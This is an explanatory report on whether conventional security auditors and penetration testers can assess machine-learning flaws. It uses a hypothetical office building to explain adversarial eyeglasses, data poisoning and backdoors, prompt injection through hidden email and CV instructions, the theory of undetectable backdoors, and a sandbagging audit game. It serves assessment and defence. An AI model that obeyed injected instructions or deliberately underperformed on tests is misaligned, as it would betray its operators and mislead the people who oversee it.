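# Can conventional security assessors evaluate vulnerabilities specific to machine learning?

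## Conventional security assessment and the four machine-learning vulnerabilities

A security assessment examines how well a system, product or organisation meets stated security objectives. Governments and companies commission assessments before they trust a system with money, personal records or access to buildings. Most assessors learned their work on ordinary software, where a programmer has written out what the machine will do. In machine learning, developers instead take a general mathematical structure, the model, and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training data. Machine-learning systems share all the weaknesses of ordinary software and add some of their own, which attackers can exploit. Buyers and regulators now expect conventional security assessors to judge these added weaknesses too. Conventional assessors are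 auditors, laboratory evaluators and penetration testers whose training and experience are in ordinary software, networks and hardware.

### Auditors, evaluators and penetration testers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its 2008 guide to security testing partly for federal agencies, which are legally required to test their security at least once a year. The guide sorts assessment methods into examination, interviewing and testing. Examination means inspecting documents, settings and logs. Interviewing means questioning the people who run the system. Testing means running the system under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

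An auditor usually assesses an organisation, relying mainly on examination and interviews. To certify a firm's security management, the auditor asks for the risk register, the access policy and the training records, talks to staff, and takes samples to see whether daily practice matches the paperwork. The auditor may never examine the firm's products.

A laboratory evaluator assesses a product against a list of requirements. The best-known rules for doing so are the Common Criteria, which are backed by security agencies from twelve countries. A sponsor commissions the evaluation, and the developer supplies the product and its design information. The evaluator carries out the prescribed work and gives a verdict on each requirement, while an evaluation authority monitors the evaluator and issues the certificate. To prevent undue influence, different entities must fill these roles, although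 one firm may be both sponsor and developer. The rules also specify how much judgement each step takes. To "check" something means to make a simple comparison that needs no expertise, while to "examine" it means to reach a verdict by expert analysis.

*CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines penetration testing as gaining assurance by attempting to breach a system with "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". CHECK is the scheme under which approved companies test government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure. Owners often expect more of a penetration test than it can give. *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a Ministry of Testing guide for software testers, compares the test to a financial audit, which confirms that the finance team's own bookkeeping works. On that view, a penetration test checks the owner's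 routine search for vulnerabilities and is a poor substitute for one. It cannot serve as that check for machine-learning flaws if the owner has no routine for finding them.

Assessors must also be shown to be competent. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements, and conformity assessment bodies are the organisations that do this by testing, inspecting, auditing or certifying. Accreditation is a national body's attestation that a conformity assessment body is competent for a stated activity, meaning that it can apply knowledge and skills to achieve an intended result. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from the European standards organisations, arranges the system in five levels. Level five is the product or organisation under assessment. Level four holds the rules for assessors'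 work in particular sectors and schemes, and level three holds the rules for auditing or certification in general. At level two the accreditation body checks the assessor's competence, and level one holds the rules that bind the accreditation body itself. Proficiency tests also check assessors and laboratories, using cases whose correct answer the organiser knows. An EU state may formally appoint a conformity assessment body to carry out assessments that EU law requires, which makes it a notified body. Accreditation covers only the activity it names, so a laboratory's accreditation for testing smart cards does not show that it can test face recognition.

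### What conventional assessment relies on

All three professions need a written specification. In the definition CEN-CENELEC uses, a specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. Without a specification, an auditor has nothing to audit against, an evaluator has no requirement on which to give a verdict, and a tester cannot compare actual behaviour with expected behaviour.

Conventional security assessors also rely heavily on lists of known vulnerabilities. The UK government's *Penetration testing*, a definition of the skill for its own security staff, includes finding and testing for "public domain vulnerabilities". Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators search public vulnerability databases and should search again if 30 days or more pass before they finish the final version of their report. This works because a flaw in one version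 of a software library is the same wherever that version runs, so an assessor who identifies the version has often identified the problem.

In a conventional security assessment, others must be able to locate and reproduce a finding. Common Criteria evaluators must keep records detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct their work. NIST asks assessors to use a repeatable, documented method, confirm that suspected vulnerabilities are real, and analyze their root causes. Finding the cause leads to a fix, which the assessor can confirm by repeating the attack that worked before.

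SQL injection, a familiar attack on websites, shows how well conventional assessment can work. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and poorly written code passes them to the database, which runs them. An assessor can point to the field, demonstrate the attack and recommend parameterised queries, which stop the database from ever treating the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025), David C puts the peak of these attacks around 2010 and notes that they are now rare on websites.

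### A building entrance with two models

In a hypothetical office building, a camera at the turnstile photographs each arrival, and a face-recognition model compares the picture with those of enrolled staff. If it finds a match, the gate opens. Visitors email an assistant built on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The assistant reads their messages, books appointments and can issue day passes. The supplier trained the face-recognition model on photographs from the web and from its customers, and retrains it every few months.

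A conventional assessor can check whether the gate controller still has its factory password, whether the camera sends pictures over an unprotected link, and whether the booking site runs an outdated library. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST, that many AI systems are open to attacks on the underlying platform as well as on the model. An assessor who knows machine learning but nothing about networks would miss the factory password.

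How well an assessor can evaluate the model itself depends largely on access. With black-box access, an assessor can only query the system, for example by standing in front of the camera or sending the assistant an e-mail, and note what happens. White-box access means also seeing the weights, the code or the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call access between the two grey-box, such as knowing a model's design without its weights. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as the way to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. An assessor whose contract allows only queries may therefore know less than a disloyal employee of the supplier. Notified bodies face limits as well. CEN-CENELEC quotes the text of the EU's AI Act that member states' representatives approved in February 2024. Under that text, notified bodies could see training data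 where their task required it, but could access the trained model only by reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of verification had proved insufficient.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. It reaches the building's system through the camera, while the system is in normal use. Making one is an optimisation problem. Let *x* be a photograph and *f* the model, which assigns an identity to each photograph. The attacker looks for the smallest change *d* that produces a chosen identity *t*:

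minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*

Here ‖*d*‖ measures the size of the change. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how changing each pixel affects the model's output, then alter the pixels that matter most. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate these effects from the model's outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find an alteration that fools it, and use the same alteration on the target, since an alteration that fools one model often fools another.

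The attack also works outside the computer. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who printed eyeglass frames that caused face-recognition systems to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Hundreds of failed attempts at the office turnstile would attract the guard's attention, so an intruder would more likely design the frames at home using a substitute model and try the turnstile once. The pattern would have to work from different angles and in different light, which makes the attack harder.

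Relying on the specification is the conventional testing habit that works least well for machine learning. The gate's specification is to open for enrolled staff and stay shut for everyone else. A tester of ordinary software uses such a specification to divide inputs into groups and tries a few from each. This works for a form, which will almost certainly reject other over-long names if it rejects one. The tester can't assume the same of images, because a model may give different answers to two pictures that no person could tell apart. The tester can confirm that the gate stays shut for fifty strangers and still learn very little about whether it would open for another stranger in unusual glasses.

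### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It happens before the product reaches the customer, or between versions, and the attacker needs control over only some of the data. Suppose a clerk at the supplier labels several photographs of an accomplice with the name of an employee in the building. After the next retraining, the model matches the accomplice's face to that employee and the gate opens. In clean-label attacks, the attacker leaves the names correct and makes small changes to the pictures, so a colleague checking names against faces may see nothing wrong. The attacker may not need an insider. Vassilev and colleagues note that a person with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

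Ordinary quality checks usually catch poisoning that makes the model worse for everyone, because accuracy falls. They can miss targeted poisoning, which affects only a handful of cases. If the supplier tests the model on 10,000 photographs and none of them shows the attacker's accomplice, the measured accuracy may not change.

Searching lists of known vulnerabilities does not help either. A database entry describes a product and a version, but here the software is sound, and another customer may run the same code with a model trained on clean data. An assessor can still ask who may write to the photograph archive and whether anyone records where each picture came from. Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls and records of origin against targeted poisoning, and auditors are familiar with both. These questions work well for the clerk but much less well for photographs from the open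 web.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The term overlaps with data poisoning, which is a common way to plant a backdoor but can have other results too. Vassilev and colleagues trace the method to a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The model learned to connect the patch with the false label, and afterwards misclassified any image that carried it. Later work did the same to face recognition, with sunglasses and earrings as triggers. In the office building, a contractor could add training pictures of many different people wearing the same unusual earrings, each labelled with the facilities manager's name. Anyone wearing the earrings could then enter as the manager.

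The attacker must influence the training data and later have someone wear the trigger at the gate. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training code or through a ready-made model that the supplier bought from a third party. Adapting such a model to one's own staff does not necessarily remove the backdoor, since researchers have designed backdoors that survive further training of the model's last few layers on clean data.

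A backdoor is hard to evaluate because the assessor cannot reproduce a failure without knowing what triggers it. The attacker chooses a trigger that rarely occurs in normal use, so the face-recognition gate passes every routine test. In conventional software, a programmer can leave a secret password in the code, but an assessor can find it by reading the code. The model's weights are a long list of numbers, and reading them does not reveal that the trigger is, for example, a pair of earrings. Methods for reconstructing triggers exist, but they have limits and require access to the model or its data, as well as skills that code review does not teach.

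### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Of the four vulnerabilities, it requires the least from the attacker. Attacking the visitor assistant takes only an e-mail address. Below a request for an appointment, the sender adds a line in white type on a white background that says the visitor has clearance and tells the assistant to issue a pass for all floors. The sender never logs in to anything. Vassilev and colleagues call this form of the attack indirect. They also describe instructions in coded text, injections that send the model to a second page with further instructions, and e-mails that could prompt an assistant to forward private messages or pass the attack on to everyone in the user's contact list.

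This happens because developers of such assistants join their own instructions and the stranger's e-mail into one text and give it all to the model. David C explains that the model does not distinguish data from instructions, because it only predicts the next fragment from everything so far. He reports that many security professionals with web experience think prompt injection is related to SQL injection. He bases this on conversations with colleagues and gives no count, but the mistake is easy to make because both attacks disguise commands as data.

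Treating prompt injection like SQL injection leads the assessor to recommend the wrong repair. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection whatever the attacker types, but language models have no equivalent. Suppose the assessor reports the white-on-white e-mail and the supplier responds by blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The filter stops the same e-mail when the assessor resends it, so the assessor marks the finding as closed, but an attacker can still get past the filter by rewording the request. David C warns against such blocklists for this reason, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the flaw.

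He proposes using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. Put simply, an assistant processing a stranger's message should have no more privileges than the stranger. In the building, the assistant might draft a pass that a receptionist has to approve. An assessor with no knowledge of machine learning can test that limit thoroughly by trying to get a pass without the receptionist's approval. Where the assistant must act alone to be useful, the assessor again has to estimate how often it will go wrong.

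### Recognising, testing and judging

To evaluate one of these flaws, a conventional assessor must recognise that it is possible, test for it, and judge what the result means. An assessor may be able to do one of these but not another.

Assessors need to recognise machine-learning vulnerabilities before any test begins, when they agree on the scope with the client. A scope that lists the gate controller, the network and the booking site leaves out the photograph archive and the assistant's inbox, and an assessor who has never heard of poisoning has no reason to object. In the UK government's skill definition, the vulnerabilities a beginner should be able to list are those of infrastructure and web applications. The same problem has arisen with industrial control systems. Turner, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, reports an NCSC warning that testers without experience of these systems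 could overlook vulnerabilities specific to them.

The skills, tools and access needed for testing depend on the vulnerability. Anyone who can write a persuasive e-mail can attempt a prompt injection. Printing adversarial eyeglass frames requires a substitute model and optimisation code, and a serious search for a backdoor usually requires the model's weights. The tester's seniority also matters. At the second of the UK government's four skill levels, testers follow documented guidelines and run ready-made tools. They start adapting their approach to what they find at the third level.

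The results are difficult to judge even after a successful test. Suppose a tester sends the visitor assistant 200 hostile e-mails and three of them produce a pass. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions, is 1.5 per cent. In a conventional report, a single working attack proves the flaw, and the owner fixes it. Here the flaw will probably remain to some degree, so somebody has to decide whether 1.5 per cent is acceptable. If each e-mail independently had this chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would obtain at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. A real attacker may do better with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Reporting only that 98.5 per cent of attacks were blocked would therefore be accurate but could mislead the client.

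*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit of advanced AI into developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. After comparing nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, it recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits and black-box model tests. The study describes who audits what in industries such as aviation but does not measure which auditors find more flaws, so it helps more with deciding how to organise the work than with judging whether a given assessor can do it. The Common Criteria require each evaluator to demonstrate technical competence to the evaluation authority, but leave the detailed criteria to that authority. The authority would itself need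 to understand machine learning to notice that an evaluator lacked that understanding.

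## What theory says security tests can and cannot prove

### Random tests and chosen inputs

Suppose an assessor shows the office gate 10,000 photographs of strangers and it stays shut every time. If the gate opens for a share *p* of all strangers, and the assessor picked the photographs independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this 3/*n* rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for groups of more than 30 patients. For 10,000 tests, 3/*n* is 0.0003, so the assessor can report with 95 per cent confidence that the gate opens for at most three strangers in 10,000. If 100 strangers try the gate each day, it could still open wrongly about once a month.

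Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to the sets of harmful requests that developers use to test language models. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520. Reducing that chance below 5 per cent takes 2,995 requests, or 29,956 for a model that fails once in 10,000. These figures assume that the requests are independent, but many are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the requests come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 of them provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur still defends such tests for common failures, since 299 requests without a harmful answer make a failure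 rate of one in a hundred implausible.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing. The tester keeps recalculating an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a failure nobody has seen yet, and stops once the bound drops below a chosen limit. The basic method assumes that the tester draws inputs independently from one fixed source.

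All these bounds apply only to inputs from the source the tester sampled, and an attacker has no reason to use that source. Kaur argues that a clean result then proves nothing. If all of a system's failures lie in a region that test inputs almost never reach and real inputs almost always do, the tests come out clean and the system fails nearly every time it is used. In the building example, 0.0003 is an average over strangers with ordinary faces, so it does not apply to an intruder who has chosen printed glasses that get past the system.

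A backdoor in a language model shows how large the gap can be. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token triggers. A tester who tries 10,000 of them at random has about a 3 in 10²⁰ chance of hitting the right one. Trying them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years.

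Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses the general case. If the trigger appears in a share ε of the test inputs, a tester needs 1/ε tests on average to encounter it, and about 3/ε for a 95 per cent chance. In Srivastava's worst case, the triggers are scattered at random and the model behaves exactly like a clean one on all other inputs. Choosing each query based on earlier answers then does not help, and the chance of finding a trigger after *m* queries is at most *m*ε. But a real backdoored model may react faintly to part of its trigger, and a tester with white-box access may be able to reconstruct the whole trigger from that reaction. Cryptographers have asked whether white-box access always gives the tester a chance to do this.

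### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to secretly sell applicants advice on which few digits of their application to change so that the model approves it. The paper defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes searches like the ten-billion-year one.

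The company can use a digital signature to hide a backdoor from an assessor who can only query the model. Only the holder of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. The company adds a small component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The check fails for ordinary applications, and the model gives its original answer. When an applicant has put a valid signature into the least important digits, the check succeeds and the component overrides the answer. The assessor would have to forge a signature to find such an input without the secret key. The proof works for any model and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and much of cryptography also assumes they exist. An assessor with white-box access has a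 better chance, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the component inside the model.

They also built a backdoor that survives white-box inspection, in a simpler kind of model called a random Fourier feature network. Its answer to an input *x* is the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* at random from a Gaussian distribution, keeps them fixed, and fits only the weights *wᵢ* to the training data. The dishonest trainer does the same with the same data, but draws the *gᵢ* from a different distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding the key to *x* shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the answer flips.

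To notice anything odd about the *gᵢ*, an assessor would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. It is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An assessor who has every weight and all the training data may still be unable to tell. A proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would help only if it also covered the random numbers.

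The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that the backdoors attackers use are undetectable. Its white-box part covers networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than the office's face-recognition model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors would survive further training. They also expected that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably leave statistical traces that a detector could find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key to the cosine backdoor can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the ones the key provides. A company that used this construction would escape detection, but its customers would have no reason to buy the key.

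Later constructions are closer to models in use. Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. The backdoor lets the trainer make large changes to an input while leaving the output almost the same, and even an assessor with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling the model from an honest one. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. They add a faint pattern to some of the weights, then cover it with random noise. On one standard image collection, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean one, so an assessor who had the original could still see that someone had changed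 the weights.

The theory is less complete for language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a way to build a backdoor into transformers, the usual design of language models, that no efficient attacker can trigger even with full access to the weights. However, there is no proof that an inspector could not tell the resulting model from a clean one. Other researchers have a more general method based on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it functions, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider this method far from practical.

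What a security test can prove depends heavily on who could have tampered with the model. The loan company controls the weights and the random numbers, while the contractor who sends mislabelled earring photographs to the gate's supplier controls only some training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through labels cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection. If training teaches the model a trigger rule from labelled examples, then the rule can be learned from such examples, so a defender with as many of them can repeat the training run and recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model will not learn it either, and the attack fails. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted recovery.

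The proof assumes that the defender already has inputs labeled as containing the trigger. An assessor at the office gate who doesn't know about the earrings has no such inputs. Kaneko distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting a backdoor, and the result covers only recovery. For poisoned models, then, the assessor's main problem is getting examples. Someone investigating a break-in may have some when a certifier working before launch does not.

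### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how an owner might remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs one cannot see and does no harm if there are none, and credit the comparison to Or Zamir. The method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find *x* + *y* without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks the program to add the two results. All three answers are correct more than half the time. Repeating this with fresh values of *u* and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even if the program gets *x* + *y* itself wrong.

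The same approach works on a model if the true relationship it has learned is simple enough. When the right answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, a wrapper around the model can query it at random points that look like ordinary inputs and combine the answers into one for the input of interest. The wrapper never needs the model's answer to that input, which is the one the attacker chose to corrupt. Goldwasser and colleagues give versions for linear and polynomial relationships, and for some yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. All of them need only black-box access and assume only that the model has good average accuracy, which random testing is well suited to measuring.

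A face's identity is not close to a linear function of its pixel values, so the wrapper would not protect the gate. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that a universal version of the wrapper is unlikely. In its setting, where the trigger is random, defending against a backdoor can be easier than learning the task from scratch, but no efficient defence exists for classes of model rich enough to support obfuscation. Where the wrapper does apply, a conventional assessor can check whether the owner runs it and whether the relationship between input and output is as simple as the proof requires.

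### Robustness within a radius

A model *f* is robust at an input *x* within radius *r* if *f*(*x* + *d*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *d* with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *r*. Attacking the model and failing does not establish this, because a better attack might succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove it for a modified version of the model. The smoothed model adds random Gaussian noise to the picture many times, asks the original model to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, *p*A a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent answer, and *p*B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The smoothed model's answer then cannot change within the radius

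*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Take σ = 0.25 and suppose the top answer has a probability of at least 97.7 per cent, leaving at most 2.3 per cent for any other. These correspond to +2 and −2 standard deviations, so *R* = 0.125 × 4 = 0.5.

The tester can only estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the certificate has a chance of being wrong, which can be made as small as desired. In this case, sampling does support a claim about inputs that an attacker chooses, because the defender adds the noise after the attacker has acted and the theorem covers every change within the radius, including untested ones.

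The guarantee reduces accuracy and covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the smoothed model of Cohen and colleagues gave correct answers with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images. Without any attack, it was right for 67 per cent. A change of size 0.5 can alter one pixel value by 127 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixel values by 4 steps each. If a pair of printed glasses changed 2,000 pixel values by 100 steps each, the size of the change would be about 17.5, which is 35 times the certified radius. An intruder wearing the glasses could therefore get past the office camera even if its certificate was valid.

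A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) note that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. The smoothed model will then consistently give the wrong answer there.

Exact verification checks the original model to determine whether any harmful change exists. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a verifier knew which units were passing on their numbers, the network would reduce to linear equations, which a computer can handle quickly. With 100 units that could each be in either state, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. Good tools rule out most of them in groups, but *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that an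 exact method's search time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

Finding a harmful change is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect that no efficient general method exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the difficulty holds even for networks only four units wide. If such a network feeds its output back into itself with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can reliably approximate its worst output.

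Searching for backdoors is even harder, because the assessor must determine whether any trigger works on all inputs, and each candidate trigger is a separate verification problem. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that for triggers built from a fixed set of values, no manageable number of robustness checks can settle the question unless a widely held belief about computation is false. This result covers the worst case, and Wurm notes that particular networks may still be easy to check.

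An annual competition shows what exact tools can do in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and still call neural network verification an open problem. Each set of problems had a total time limit of six hours. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for running out of time, and they lost 150 for a wrong answer.

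The organisers also had to deal with rounding, because the specifications describe exact arithmetic but computers round, so two programs running the same network may disagree near a boundary. The rules gave full points for counterexamples that missed the required output by up to 0.0001, but did not let those counterexamples overturn another tool's proof. An assessor who receives a verification report therefore has to check which software ran the model as well as which property the tool proved. For a face-recognition model, the property will be something like robustness around each photograph on a list, because nobody can write a formula covering every photograph of a stranger.

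### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

A radius is of little use against prompt injection, because the attacker may write any text. David C argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection because a language model has no point at which it handles data and instructions differently, so engineers have nowhere to enforce the distinction. SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that others will open) and buffer overflows (writing past the end of a program's memory area) all make a machine run an attacker's data as instructions. In each case, the machine handles data and instructions differently somewhere, and engineers can enforce the difference there. Some ARM processors, for example, tag areas of memory with their purpose.

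Researchers have tried to add a boundary by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, marking untrusted text as data, or scanning it for attacks. David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks harder, but says they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

This argument is based on how current models work, and no theorem supports it. A future model might take instructions and data through separate channels. Even then, the visitor assistant would have to let the e-mail influence what it does, because a visitor who writes "please book me in for Tuesday at ten" is making a legitimate request. That request differs from a malicious one in what the sender is entitled to ask for, which the words alone may not show.

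David C suggests thinking of a language model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. He says a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if the owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

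One reply is that the model need not be secure if the system around it is, and David C himself puts most of his hope in design. This reply is convincing for the building's passes, because ordinary code requires a receptionist to approve each one, and no e-mail can get round that rule. The receptionist is less well protected, because the model wrote the draft after reading the attacker's e-mail, so the attacker may have influenced how harmless the draft looks.

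Limiting what the assistant can see is harder. To suggest a meeting time, it needs information from an employee's calendar, which a stranger isn't allowed to read. The developer can have ordinary code pass on only the free slots. If the assistant receives the full calendar instead, a cleverly worded e-mail might get it to include private details in its reply. Each such limit makes the assistant safer but less useful, so someone has to decide how much to restrict it.

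System design helps least when an attacker targets the model's judgement. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether each CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The system has no dangerous tool for a designer to remove, because it only scores CVs. The recruiter could check the results by reading every CV, but would then have little reason to use the model.

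### Ordinary software

Testing cannot prove ordinary software secure either. The 3/*n* bound applies to a web form as it does to a gate, and in both cases it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker. A secret password hidden in ordinary code is as hard to find by testing as the five-token trigger. A random 78-bit password has about as many possibilities, and no realistic number of queries will find it. Computer scientists knew long before neural networks were run in loops that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden.

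Exact verification takes more computation for neural networks than for ordinary programs, but the difference is one of degree. Proofs about ordinary programs can also take impossibly long in the worst case, and engineers cope by keeping the critical parts small. Ladner and colleagues describe the verification of traditionally designed systems as successful and the verification of neural networks as well behind.

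Reading the code is harder to classify. It would expose the hidden password, but the cosine backdoor shows that even complete access to a model may not reveal a backdoor. Programmers can obfuscate ordinary software too, but a buyer can insist on readable source code. A large model's weights have no readable version that a supplier could provide.

Testing machine learning differs in kind from testing conventional software because the required behaviour can't be specified as precisely. "The database never runs the contents of this field as a command" is a precise statement about a program, and a developer can write the program so that it is true. Nobody can state as precisely what makes a photograph show a particular employee, or what makes an e-mail an attack. If a developer has moved every database query to the parameterised form, an assessor can check the code for missed queries and so rule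 out SQL injection for every possible input to those queries. An assessor who has sent the visitor assistant 10,000 hostile e-mails without obtaining a pass knows only how it responds to similar e-mails.

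## Experiments with people looking for flaws in AI systems

Theory limits what any test can prove, but it does not predict how much a particular person will find. Researchers have measured this directly by giving people systems whose flaws the organiser knows and counting what they discover. Participants have included students, small research teams and thousands of contest entrants. Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection.

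### Security students and a poisoned chatbot

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, tried out a data-poisoning exercise on people with security training. They recruited 15 Carnegie Mellon University students with posters asking for security enthusiasts. Ten named information security as a speciality, and two named AI. All but one had used capture-the-flag platforms, where players learn security by breaking into prepared systems to retrieve a hidden string.

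The students had 15 minutes for each of two challenges. In the first, they typed sentences into a text classifier that retrained itself after every entry, and had to bring its confidence above 80 per cent on six test cases. Twelve managed it, but they only had to give the model good examples, so this was not an attack. In the second, a bakery's chatbot learned from what its customers typed, and the students had to feed it misleading messages until it misidentified the best-selling cookie. The instructions specified the target and the player's access to the training data, but nobody succeeded.

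None of the 15 students solved the second challenge, which may be due to lack of time as well as lack of skill. Seven thought 15 minutes was too short and suggested half an hour on average. The other eight thought they had had enough time, and an assessor with the same impression might stop there and report that they found no flaws. The sample is also small, so the true success rate for students like these could still be as high as 18 per cent. Two AI specialists are too few to show whether machine-learning experience would have helped.

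The students' earlier practice may help explain their results. Nine said that capture-the-flag platforms had taught them about attacking websites, but only one had learned anything there about attacking machine learning.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 working professionals, but gave them no challenges. They concluded that those with a cybersecurity education were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, citing a value of 0.035 from Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples. But that is only the probability of the exact table of answers they observed. The test requires adding the probability of every other table that is at least as unlikely, which gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If anything, the answers suggest the opposite of their conclusion, since three of the five people without a cybersecurity education called security "extremely relevant"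 to machine learning, compared with one of the seven who had one.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

The students knew which flaw to exploit, but an assessor looking for a backdoor has to work out whether there is one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a team this harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means that a model performs worse on a test than it could. A red team of three or four people trained five language models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a secret password. These two closely resembled backdoored models, since their behaviour depended on a trigger that the examiners did not have. The other three did not sandbag. A blue team, also of three or four people, had to identify the sandbagging models.

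In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could query the models and measure their internal activity, but could not train them. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Calling all five models honest would have got three right.

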